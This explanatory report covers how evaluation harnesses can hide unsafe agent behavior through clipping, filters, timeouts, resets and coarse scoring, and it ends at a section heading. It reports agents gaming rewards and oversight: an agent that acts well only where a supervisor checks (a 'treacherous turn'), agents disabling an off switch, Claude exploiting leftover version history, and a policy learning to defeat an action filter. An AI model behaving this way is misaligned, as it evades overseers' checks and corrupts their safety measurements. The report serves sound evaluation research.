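# How evaluation harnesses hide dangerous agent behavior: clipping, timeouts, resets and swallowed errors

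## What an evaluation harness does and how it can hide behavior

An evaluation harness is the code that runs an AI agent on test tasks and turns the results into a score. AI developers and outside evaluators rely on it when they report how capable an agent is or how often it does something dangerous. The harness also trims commands that fall outside the allowed range, stops attempts that run too long, resets the test environment between attempts, and catches errors so that one crash doesn't end the whole test. Any of these steps can keep a dangerous act out of the score, usually without anyone intending it.

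The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An *agent* receives an observation and returns an action. The *environment*, which may be a physics simulator or a computer with files and a command line, changes state in response to the action and returns a new observation. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in any situation. A *run* (an episode in reinforcement learning) is one complete attempt at one task, and the *rollout record* is its stored trace.

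Language-model agents fit the same scheme, but a language model alone only takes in text and outputs text. To act, it needs prompts, tool descriptions, memory and a loop that carries out its tool calls, which together make up the *agent scaffold*. The same model can behave very differently under different scaffolds, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, so the policy belongs to the model and the scaffold together.

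### Two things called a harness

By 2026, writers on AI agents were using "harness" for both the test code and the scaffold, the layer that turns a model into an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word to software testing, where a test harness was the set of scripts and stand-in components that ran a program under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word for suites that run a model on standard tasks and grade it, and makers of coding agents then applied it to the scaffold.

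Published definitions of "harness" conflict. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as the "model-facing structure" that lets a model carry out a task, including prompts, tools, control logic, memory, retries and validators. Its glossary has a separate entry for scoring. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a proposal for publishing the records behind agent scores, uses "evaluation harness" for the code that runs tasks, calls models or tools, and scores outputs. The first kind of harness wraps a model and the second wraps an agent, a difference that *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes as "Same word, opposite direction of wrapping." Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both. To keep them distinct, this report calls the test code the *harness* and the layer around the model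 the *scaffold*.

This matters because a scaffold normally ships with the product and the test code does not. When the scaffold retries a failed tool call, users get the same behavior that evaluators saw. But if the test code reruns a crashed attempt without reporting it, the score leaves out a failure that still happens in use.

An evaluation harness can affect a run while it is going on as well as judge it afterward, and a good deal of the hiding happens during the run. In Anthropic's definition, the harness also provides the instructions and tools, and test code routinely alters actions and enforces step limits mid-run. De Macedo's distinction, which rests partly on the scaffold acting during a run and the harness judging it afterward, therefore seems too simple.

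### One step through the code

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, long the standard library for reinforcement-learning environments. Each Gymnasium environment has two main functions, `reset`, which puts the environment in a starting state, and `step`, which executes one action. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gives the standard loop, which calls `reset` once and then `step` repeatedly until the run ends. A developer can also add *wrappers*, layers of code around the environment that change the actions going in or the observations, rewards and stop signals coming out. Farama Foundation's *List of Wrappers* has more than thirty ready-made ones.

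Suppose the agent controls a simulated walking robot whose knee motor accepts a torque between −1 and 1. The policy reads the observation and outputs 3.7. If the harness stores only the actions it executes, nobody will later know about the 3.7. Similarly, a log can omit a tool call that a language-model agent wrote, such as a command to delete a directory.

The request then passes through an action wrapper. Gymnasium's ClipAction replaces any out-of-range value with the nearest value in range, so the motor receives 1, just as it would if the policy had requested 1. A permission check that refuses the delete command similarly prevents the requested action from being carried out.

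Next the environment executes the action. The harness can miss behavior at this stage if it doesn't record an observation after every step. The RepeatAction wrapper, for example, executes one action several times and returns the summed reward with only the last observation. If the robot's leg strikes a bystander on the second of four repeats and has swung clear by the fourth, the returned observation doesn't show the contact.

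The simulator or the harness may now check whether the new state makes sense. If a joint is moving faster than a set maximum, the code might reduce its speed to that maximum (a *state clamp*), end the run, or raise an error. If the code clamps the speed, the record shows a fast joint but not that the agent had driven the simulation into an impossible state.

The environment then returns an observation and a reward. For example, it might give a reward of −500 for crushing a bystander and −1 for scuffing a wall. A ClipReward wrapper set to the range −1 to 1 turns both into −1. Wrappers are nested, so their order also matters. For the crushed bystander, a recorder stores −500 if it sits inside the clipping wrapper and −1 if it sits outside.

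Along with the reward, `step` returns two flags that determine whether the loop stops. The termination flag is set when the state reached ends the episode, such as after a fall, and the truncation flag is set when a limit ends it. Gymnasium applies a time-limit wrapper by default. Once the loop stops, there is no way to know what the robot would have done on the next step.

The Autoreset wrapper then resets the environment automatically. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every attempt, after seeing its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. But the reset also erases the dent in the wall, the altered file and the running background process, unless the harness saved the final state first.

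The last stage is scoring. A recorder such as RecordEpisodeStatistics reduces a run of perhaps a thousand steps to two numbers, total reward and length. Masters and colleagues divide this stage into a *view*, the fields of the record that an analysis uses, and a *reporting rule*, the procedure that turns those fields into a published score and determines how failed runs are handled. Either can drop information that readers can't recover from the score alone. None of the 50 code repositories they audited reported failed runs beside the headline score.

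### Four kinds of masking

A *harness intervention* is anything the harness does that changes what happens in a run or what the run's record contains. *Masking* occurs when an intervention keeps unsafe behavior out of the reported result. To detect masking, an evaluator can ask whether a reassuring result would look different if the agent were unsafe. If it would not, the result is a *false safety signal*. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe agent is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one, and under complete masking both are equally likely to produce it.

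The simplest way a harness hides behavior is by preventing the act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted attempted violations separately from violations that took effect. In one condition, Meta's model Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, because the test environment blocked the rest. A score based on outcomes would be 41%, and with stricter blocking it would have been zero even if the model behaved the same way. Some benchmarks have rules that score only outcomes. Under the criterion for destructive operations in *Workerville* (2026), a run is safe if no high-impact operation went through, and failed tool calls don't count against the agent. That is a reasonable way to measure harm done, but a weak measure of what the agent is inclined to do.

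A harness can also end a run before the dangerous behavior occurs. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that ends its last lap on course to crash just past the finish line. The run ends at the finish line, so the crash never happens. This is fine for winning races, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether the car was safe to ride in would need to simulate a few more seconds.

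Sometimes the act happens but the trace of it disappears. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe agents that return a correct, harmless-looking answer after opening resources they had no permission to use, or after passing private information to the wrong agent. A grader that reads only the answer marks these runs as successes. Masters and colleagues found such cases when they re-examined GAP, a partial public release of tool-safety runs, where 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. They could find this only because the release still contained the calls.

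In the remaining kind, the agent does nothing dangerous, but the run is uninformative and the reporting rule counts it as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, sorts what an agent does at each safety-critical moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. If an agent acts safely in 40 of 100 such moments, acts unsafely in 10 and does nothing useful in 50, a rule that counts everything except unsafe actions as safe gives a safety rate of 90%. Counting only the safe actions gives 40%, and leaving out the moments with no useful action gives 80%. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), another phone benchmark, excludes runs from its calculation if the agent was not capable enough to reach the planted attack.

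These kinds can combine. For example, a permission check blocks a tool call, the blocked call raises an error that ends the run, and the reporting rule labels the run "no harm".

### The policy and the system

A test that uses an intervention can still be accurate if the deployed system has the same intervention. Suppose the maker of the walking robot sells it with the same torque limiter that the evaluators used. The motor never receives 3.7 in the test or in the field, so the test accurately shows how the robot moves. However, it doesn't show that the policy keeps outputting 3.7.

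Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give this a formal basis. They write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy π chooses action a in state s, and add a second function, P_A(a | π, s), for the probability that a is the action actually executed. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behavior the *empirical policy*. Without any intervention the two coincide. One of their examples is a constraint that removes forbidden actions and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Applied to two very different drivers in the same state, it gives this:

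| Action | Reckless policy | Careful policy | Executed, for either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coast | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ram the barrier | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

If the harness records only executed actions, the two drivers will look the same however many times the test visits this state. *Policy safety* is a property of the virtual policy, while *system safety* is a property of the empirical policy under the interventions present in deployment. A test run with the constraint on provides evidence about system safety if the deployed product has the same constraint and it works as well there as in the lab. The test provides very little evidence about policy safety, which still matters for a product with good guardrails because guardrails can fail, and an agent may have some other route to the same harm, as *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment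 in LLM Agents* argues.

Research on safety filters, programs that replace a dangerous action with a similar safe one, covers both situations. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained drone controllers behind a filter. They warn that such a controller may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, though they say this is not a problem in their own work because the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) covers the case where the same filter runs in training and deployment. It proves that if the filter stops every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best policy that the safety constraints allow. The paper also cites earlier studies in which a policy with no information about its filter could attempt unsafe actions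 repeatedly.

Removing a safety filter can reveal dangerous behavior that the filter hid. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trained small teams of simulated robots to cross a crowded space while a filter corrected their unsafe moves. When tested without the filter, robots trained with a standard learning algorithm all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. During training, the filter had turned many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm got no information about what those proposals would have led to. The filter therefore helped to create some of the unsafe behavior as well as hiding it. When the robots also learned to imitate the filter in near-collision situations, they had no collisions in the same test.

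*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) measures the hiding alone more cleanly, in trials of robot policies on real hardware with a filter switched on and then off. The robots completed about 80% of their tasks either way. The researchers saw no violations of the safety constraints with the filter on, but with it off, every run contained violations and the robots spent 56% of the time in an unsafe state.

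## Clipped and overridden actions: what the agent chose and what was carried out

Suppose a policy outputs a torque of 7, and a wrapper clips torques to the range −1 to 1. The motor applies 1, and a log of executed actions shows 1. An engineer then installs the same policy on a stronger motor that accepts torques up to 10, and widens the wrapper's range to match. This motor applies 7, which is seven times the largest torque the joint received in any test.

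The clip computes max(−1, min(a, 1)) for an output a. Outputs of 1, 1.2, 7 and 5,000 all become 1, so nobody can recover the output from an executed action of 1. Many logged values of exactly 1 suggest that the policy often exceeded the limit, but don't show by how much. Clipping also affects training, because the robot moves the same way and earns the same reward whether the policy outputs 1.2 or 7. Unless the designer penalizes large outputs, nothing in training pushes the output from 7 back toward 1.

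This becomes a problem when the limit exists only in the test code, or when someone later changes the hardware.

### Four ways to change an action

Clipping applies the same range in every state, so it can't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. A torque of 1 passes through unchanged even when it swings a leg into a bystander. Three other interventions take the state into account, and each appears differently in the record.

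A harness can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark of methods with hard safety guarantees, calls this *action masking* (here "masking" does not mean hiding unsafe behavior). The constraint on the two drivers in the earlier example worked this way. A log of both requested and executed actions would show nothing wrong, because the policy never requests the forbidden action. To see whether the policy favored that action, the evaluator would have to save the policy's probabilities from before the removal. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) packages this intervention as an environment wrapper that supplies a list of allowed actions at every training step. In one of its tasks, an agent trained without the wrapper reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping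 into lava throughout training.

A safety filter, also called a shield, intervenes only after the policy has chosen an action. Krasowski and colleagues divide these filters into projection, which picks the safe action nearest to the original, and replacement, which substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the original, such as a random one or the output of a backup controller. Projection concentrates executed actions on the edge of the safe set, much as clipping does at 1. A log of requested and executed actions is enough to show every intervention by a filter, but not by action masking.

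In a *human takeover*, a person takes control, often for a while. The record then doesn't show what the system would have done from that moment on, and finding out requires a simulation.

### The Modified-Action Markov Decision Process

Langlois and Everitt cover all of these cases with one model. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process (MAMDP) adds P_A(a | π, s), the *action-selection function*, which turns the virtual policy π into the empirical policy. For clipping at 1, P_A assigns to action 1 the total probability that π assigns to torques of 1 or more.

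P_A takes the whole policy as input, rather than only the current action. The model can therefore describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations before letting it act, or who first simulates the policy in another situation. It also covers accidental changes, such as a worn actuator or errors from compressing a policy to fit on small hardware.

In an ordinary MDP, the usual training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove in four propositions that these objectives lead to different policies when a learning algorithm trains with its actions modified by P_A.

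Proposition 1 concerns algorithms that maximize reward directly, such as evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and favor those that earn more, without looking at individual steps. They maximize the expected value of the sum of γᵗR_t, where the rewards come from the executed actions. By Proposition 1, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP, modification included. The algorithm will therefore favor a way of getting around the modification if it raises the reward.

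Proposition 2 concerns Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state: the discounted reward to expect from executing a in s and acting optimally afterward. Its objective is to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

and to choose the action with the highest Q in each state. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. The maximum runs over all actions, including any that the harness would block. The solution is therefore the optimal policy for the underlying MDP, as if nobody were modifying anything.

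Propositions 3 and 4 concern Sarsa, an algorithm that uses the value of the policy's next action where Q-learning uses the maximum. When a harness changes actions, "the next action" could mean the one the policy chose or the one that was executed. Virtual Sarsa draws it from π, and Proposition 3 shows that its objective has the same solution as Q-learning's. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, and by Proposition 4 the values it computes for any fixed policy are the true values of the executed behavior. But it accounts only for interventions later in the run, and still picks its current action as if nothing would change it. In some environments no policy satisfies both of Empirical Sarsa's equations, and the paper constructs an example.

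The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the algorithm to execute every action in every state infinitely often. If a filter always blocks an action, the algorithm never learns its value. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) reports what looks like a practical version of this problem. When the action shield completely suppressed risky actions during training, learning diverged, probably because the robot explored too little.

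Q-learning must also receive the executed action, not the requested one. If the training record stores the requested action, the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment's dynamics and adapts to it after all. Both actions are used in practice. Krasowski and colleagues list four conventions: store the requested action, store it with a penalty for each correction, store the executed action, or store both versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action for training value estimates, which would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never took place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, need the requested action. The choice of which action to log can therefore affect whether a policy learns to ignore a filter or to rely on it.

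### What the gridworld experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task as intended, for a reward of 0 in Sim or 2 in Real, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 in Sim or 3 in Real. Aborting gives −3. Whenever the agent reaches Real, a supervisor simulates its policy in Sim and changes the real action to Abort if the simulated policy exploits the flaw.

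| Algorithm | First choice | Action in Sim | Action in Real | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | Supervisor forces Abort, reward −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | Supervisor forces Abort, reward −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | Exploits in Sim, reward 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | Passes the check and exploits in Real, reward 3 |

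Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

Q-learning keeps choosing an action that nearly always ends in −3 because of how it assigns rewards. When the supervisor steps in, the executed action is Abort, so Q-learning assigns the −3 to Abort. During training the agent acts at random some of the time, so the simulated check occasionally comes out clean and an Exploit in Real goes through. Q-learning assigns that reward of 3 to Exploit. The resulting policy performs terribly under supervision, even though the estimate for each action is correct.

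The evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor checks and to exploit the flawed reward where the stakes are higher, which the paper calls a kind of "treacherous turn". A log of interventions would have many entries for Q-learning and almost none for the evolution strategy, even though the evolution strategy is the only one of the four agents that regularly succeeds in exploiting the reward in Real. Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the better agents despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

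Ignoring interventions isn't always good. The paper also used two gridworlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can pick up a bottle for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that accounts for changes to its actions will avoid both damaging itself and being stopped.

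A further experiment shows how much the requested and executed actions can differ. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment is more likely to execute actions to which the policy gives low probability. Q-learning put all its probability on the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst action and 2% on the best, and earned 0.55. Without this inversion, the second policy would earn −0.63, so a policy that scores well because it has adapted to a modification can fail when the modification is removed.

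These results don't settle what happens with modern robot controllers, many of which are trained with policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a network's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tried one of them, REINFORCE, found that it behaves differently from all the other methods they tried, and left its analysis to future work. Evidence about policy-gradient methods has to come from experiments that remove the filter.

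### Taking the filter away

The cleanest comparison runs the same trained policy with the filter and then without it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a flat world full of obstacles. The filter uses a control barrier function h, which depends on the robot's position and is positive where the robot is safe. Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter keeps h from shrinking faster than a rate α times h, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. If α is 2 per second and the robot is half a meter from a wall, it may approach at no more than 1 meter per second. When the policy outputs a faster approach, the filter removes the excess and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

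They trained four versions of the policy with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and counted how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments. Failures were collisions with an obstacle or wall.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
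| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained behind the filter have nearly the same success rate with the filter on, but differ by 54 percentage points with it off. An evaluator who tested only with the filter on could not tell them apart by success rate. The filter-only policy also did worse than a policy that never had any protection. This is evidence that it relied on the filter, because the two should have scored about the same if the filter had only hidden the usual unsafe habits.

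The penalty in the last two rows lowers the reward whenever the policy's output would break the safety condition, and lowers it more the further the filter has to move the action. This gives the algorithm information that the filter otherwise removes. Even so, failures rose from 1% to 7.3% when the researchers switched the filter off. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot with a similar filter and penalty and removes both at deployment, states explicitly that the deployed policy does not inherit the ideal safety guarantee.

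Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a second case, a simulated drone flying a figure-eight. They set the position limits slightly inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. None of the controllers violated any constraint during evaluation with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including those that had learned with a correction penalty. Performance also collapsed for some controllers. The return (total reward) of the controller with the weakest penalty fell from 212.6 to 11.2, out of a maximum of 250. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the average return stayed at 210.7, although it varied more between runs. That controller still violated the constraints, so a steady average return after removing a filter doesn't show that the policy is safe on its own.

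The drone study also includes controllers trained without a filter. The standard one had a return of 222.1 when it flew alone and 200.2 when the filter was added afterward. Violations occurred in 82.8% of its training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filtered controllers. Filtering during training is therefore useful, especially on physical hardware, and the researchers advise keeping the filter on.

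A unsafe policy can look safe when a filter, or shield, corrects its actions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this by deliberately cutting off a competent navigation policy's lidar, the laser sensor that detects obstacles. With the shield on, the policy still had zero collisions. This is an impressive result for the shield, but it makes the collision count useless for judging the policy, because the count is zero whether or not the robot can detect obstacles.

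Other measures can recover some of the information that the collision count loses. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training. For the second group, it counts how often the shield intervened. That count would reveal a policy that relies on its shield, and a harness can collect it with very little overhead. Task success is much less informative. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests robot-arm policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The shield cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes, but task success barely changed, from 62.93% to 61.38%.

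Some studies compare shielded agents with agents that trained without a shield from the start, which doesn't show what the shielded agents would do without the shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) made this comparison and found that shielded agents never reached an unsafe state, while unshielded agents still did after training in all but one environment. The result shows that the shield works and that ordinary training often fails to produce safe behavior.

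### When the filter ships with the product

One objection is that nobody plans to remove the safety filter. If a robot ships with one, testing the policy without it measures a product that doesn't exist.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* makes the strongest technical case for this view, but its theorem requires a perfect filter, one that stops every violation and leaves safe actions alone. It also requires that every run start in a state from which safety is still achievable, and that the environment's dynamics and the filter not change over time.

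The paper's experiments show how much depends on the quality of the filter. A simulated car had to reach a goal, or follow a circle, without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated the outcome of each proposed action and checked that the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Checking for a standstill works because a stopped car is safe in that environment, but a drone in flight or a robot halfway up a staircase has no equally simple safe state.

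So the reply is right about system safety only if the filter in the test matches the one in the product, including its settings and working conditions. A filter that assumes accurate distance readings, for example, needs to be tested with the real sensors. The evaluator also has to report any harm the filter fails to prevent. With the robot-arm shield above, collisions still occurred in more than a quarter of episodes, and a report that said only "tested with a safety shield" would give readers a very different impression.

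Measuring the policy's dangerous requests is also useful when the filter will always be present. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, independently each time. A policy that makes ten such requests an hour will cause harm about once every 100 hours, while one that makes a request every thousand hours will cause harm about once every million hours. A ten-hour test would almost certainly find no harm from the second policy, and about 90% of the time it would find none from the first either. Counting requests would distinguish the two policies within about an hour.

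The assumption that misses are independent is probably too optimistic, because a policy that trains against an imperfect filter may learn where the gaps are. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Against that kind of policy, the filter would fail far more often than it does in ordinary testing.

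### Human takeovers

The same question is harder to answer when a person takes over. If a safety driver brakes in time, the record contains no collision. Removing the driver to see what would happen isn't acceptable on a public road, so the evaluator has to estimate the outcome.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo published such estimates for the company's self-driving cars in the Phoenix area in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The data cover 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven from 2019 through September 2020 with nobody behind the wheel. For each takeover, Waymo reran the driving software on the recorded sensor data, starting from the car's exact position, speed and acceleration at that moment. It used the software version that had been running on the car, because later versions had been improved using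 these same events.

Next, Waymo checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If it did, Waymo replaced the other driver's recorded path with the output of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash, since that driver might have reacted to the simulated car's actions. If there was still contact, analysts estimated its severity.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact, so a bare count of takeovers would greatly exaggerate the danger. Still, the simulations added 27 contacts to the 20 that actually happened, for a total of 47. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse result without the takeover. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, so its published figures are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

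| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| One vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The takeovers hid the type of risk as well as the amount. The actual contacts alone suggest that the main problem was other drivers rear-ending Waymo cars. The simulations add a large group of collisions at intersections and driveways, mostly with drivers who failed to yield. They also include four cases in which the Waymo car turned right across a vehicle trying to pass it, a pattern that caused no actual collisions. Five of the eight most serious events, in which airbags deployed or were expected to, occurred only in simulation. Waymo expected no severe or life-threatening injuries from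 any of the 47 events.

These estimates come from the company that built the car, and they depend on its proprietary model of human reactions. The model gives one fixed response to each situation, whereas a real driver might be distracted or unusually quick. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some takeovers they classed as harmless might have ended in a crash. They also didn't model any impact after the first. With or without simulation, 6.1 million miles is too little to estimate the rate of severe crashes. Even so, leaving out the takeovers would have meant treating all 27 avoided contacts as harmless.

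This kind of estimate is unnecessary when a car drives with nobody at the wheel. In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues later examined one million such miles in Arizona and California. They found no reported injuries and two collisions serious enough to compare with those in a national database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

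## Clipped rewards, costs and sensor readings: when the record cannot show how bad an event was

Waymo's analysts counted contacts and estimated how severe each one would be, but many harnesses only count them. Suppose two robot policies each bump into a bystander ten times during a run, and each contact lasts one step. The first policy hits with a force of 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-liter bottle of water, and the second with 5,000 newtons, about the weight of half a metric ton. If the harness assigns a cost of 1 to every step with a contact and 0 to every other step, both policies get a total cost of 10.

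Both totals show that contacts occurred, so less information is lost here than when a filter prevents the collision. But the total will mislead anyone who compares it with a limit or with the total from an earlier version of the policy. If the limit is 25, both policies pass. If retraining makes the contacts a thousand times more forceful but no more frequent, the total stays the same.

How a harness summarizes a run also matters. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the average, the maximum and a discounted sum as ways to combine violations over time. The table below applies some of these to the two policies and to a third that makes nine contacts at 5 newtons and one at 5,000 newtons.

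| Summary of the ten contacts | Gentle policy | Violent policy | One hard hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 0-or-1 costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum 0-or-1 cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average force | 5 N | 5,000 N | 504.5 N |
| Maximum force | 5 N | 5,000 N | 5,000 N |

No summary can separate the policies once the costs are 0 or 1. If the forces are available, the average makes the third policy look ten times gentler than the second, even though the third also hit a bystander hard. The maximum is probably the better single number for injuries, but it doesn't show that the second policy hits that hard every time.

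### Safety Gym's binary costs

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous objects and areas. The environment returns a safety cost separately from the reward. By default, and in every benchmark environment, the cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe on that step and 0 otherwise.

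In the slightly modified copy that comes with zifanwu's *CAL* (2024), the cost function first computes graded costs. The cost of entering a hazard zone rises as the robot gets closer to the center, and the cost of knocking a vase rises with the vase's speed. If the `constrain_indicator` option is on, as it is by default, the code then replaces every positive cost, including the total, with 1, so hitting two vases and a moving obstacle in one step still gives a total cost of 1.

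Switching the option off would recover only some of the information about severity. For pillars and moving obstacles, the graded cost is 1 per point of contact, whatever the force. An evaluator who wants the forces has to get them from the physics engine.

Binary costs can rank policies in the wrong order because they measure how long contact lasts. A robot that leans gently on a pillar for 50 steps gets a cost of 50, while one that hits the pillar at full speed and bounces off gets a cost of 1.

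Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk, and they use this to justify averaging all costs over training rather than only those above a limit. The argument works well for the hazard zones, which are just circles on the floor. It's weaker for collisions, where one unit of cost can represent a scrape or a crash. Their experiments also combine all sources of danger into one 0-or-1 cost.

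Another of their measures, normalized constraint violation, discards even more information. It subtracts the limit from a policy's average cost and replaces negative results with 0. The scoring code's default limit is 25, so policies with average costs of 0 and 25 both score 0.

Binary costs do make constraints easier to specify, and Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends them for that reason. A designer can require contact in at most 1% of steps without deciding how many light touches are as bad as one hard blow. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses even less information, a single safe or unsafe label for each whole run, because designers often can't anticipate every unsafe behavior. Its model learns to estimate how much each step contributed to the label. This may locate the bad step, but a run gets the same "unsafe" label whether the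 agent causes a bruise or a broken bone.

When the size of a violation is easy to measure, a penalty can reflect it. A joint-limit penalty in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* adds up how far each joint has moved past its soft limit. An overshoot of 0.5 radians therefore adds 50 times as much to the penalty as an overshoot of 0.01 radians.

### Clipped rewards

Reward clipping became well known through DeepMind's Atari agents of 2013 to 2015, which learned to play video games from the screen image. Point values vary widely between games, so DeepMind limited rewards to the range −1 to 1 during training in order to use the same learning settings for every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points and a ghost worth at least 200 both counted as 1. DeepMind acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones. But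 it reported results in the games' own points, so readers could still see the difference between large and small rewards.

PyTorch's *RewardClipping*, a ready-made component like Gymnasium's ClipReward, has separate settings for the names of its input and output rewards. A developer can give them different names to keep the original reward alongside the clipped one.

Some robot training code clips only negative total rewards. legged_gym, a collection of training environments for walking robots, has a setting that raises them to zero. LeggedGym-Ex, which is based on legged_gym, turns this setting on by default. Its *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows that the code adds up the rewards for things like walking at the commanded speed, subtracts penalties for things like large torques, and then raises the total to zero if it is negative.

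Suppose a robot earns 1 for its speed and has a collision on the same step, and the step's total reward is clipped so it can't fall below 0. With a collision penalty of 0.4, the total is 0.6. With a penalty of 1 or 100, it is 0. Raising the penalty above 1 doesn't change the reward, so that step's reward doesn't push the policy from a terrible collision toward a minor one.

Early in training, a clumsy robot may get a negative total reward on almost every step. Without the floor, it could improve its return by falling immediately, because a fall ends the run and stops the penalties.

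An evaluator who looks only at total reward will miss the large penalties. LeggedGym-Ex also keeps a running sum of each reward term, which it updates before applying the floor, so an unusually large collision term would show up there. But for the log, it averages these sums over many robots and divides by the maximum episode length, so a single violent step may be hard to notice.

Safety Gym also clips its main reward, to the range −10 to 10, as a "last resort against physics errors causing magnitude spikes". It prints a warning whenever this happens, but the warning doesn't include the original value.

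### Clipped observations

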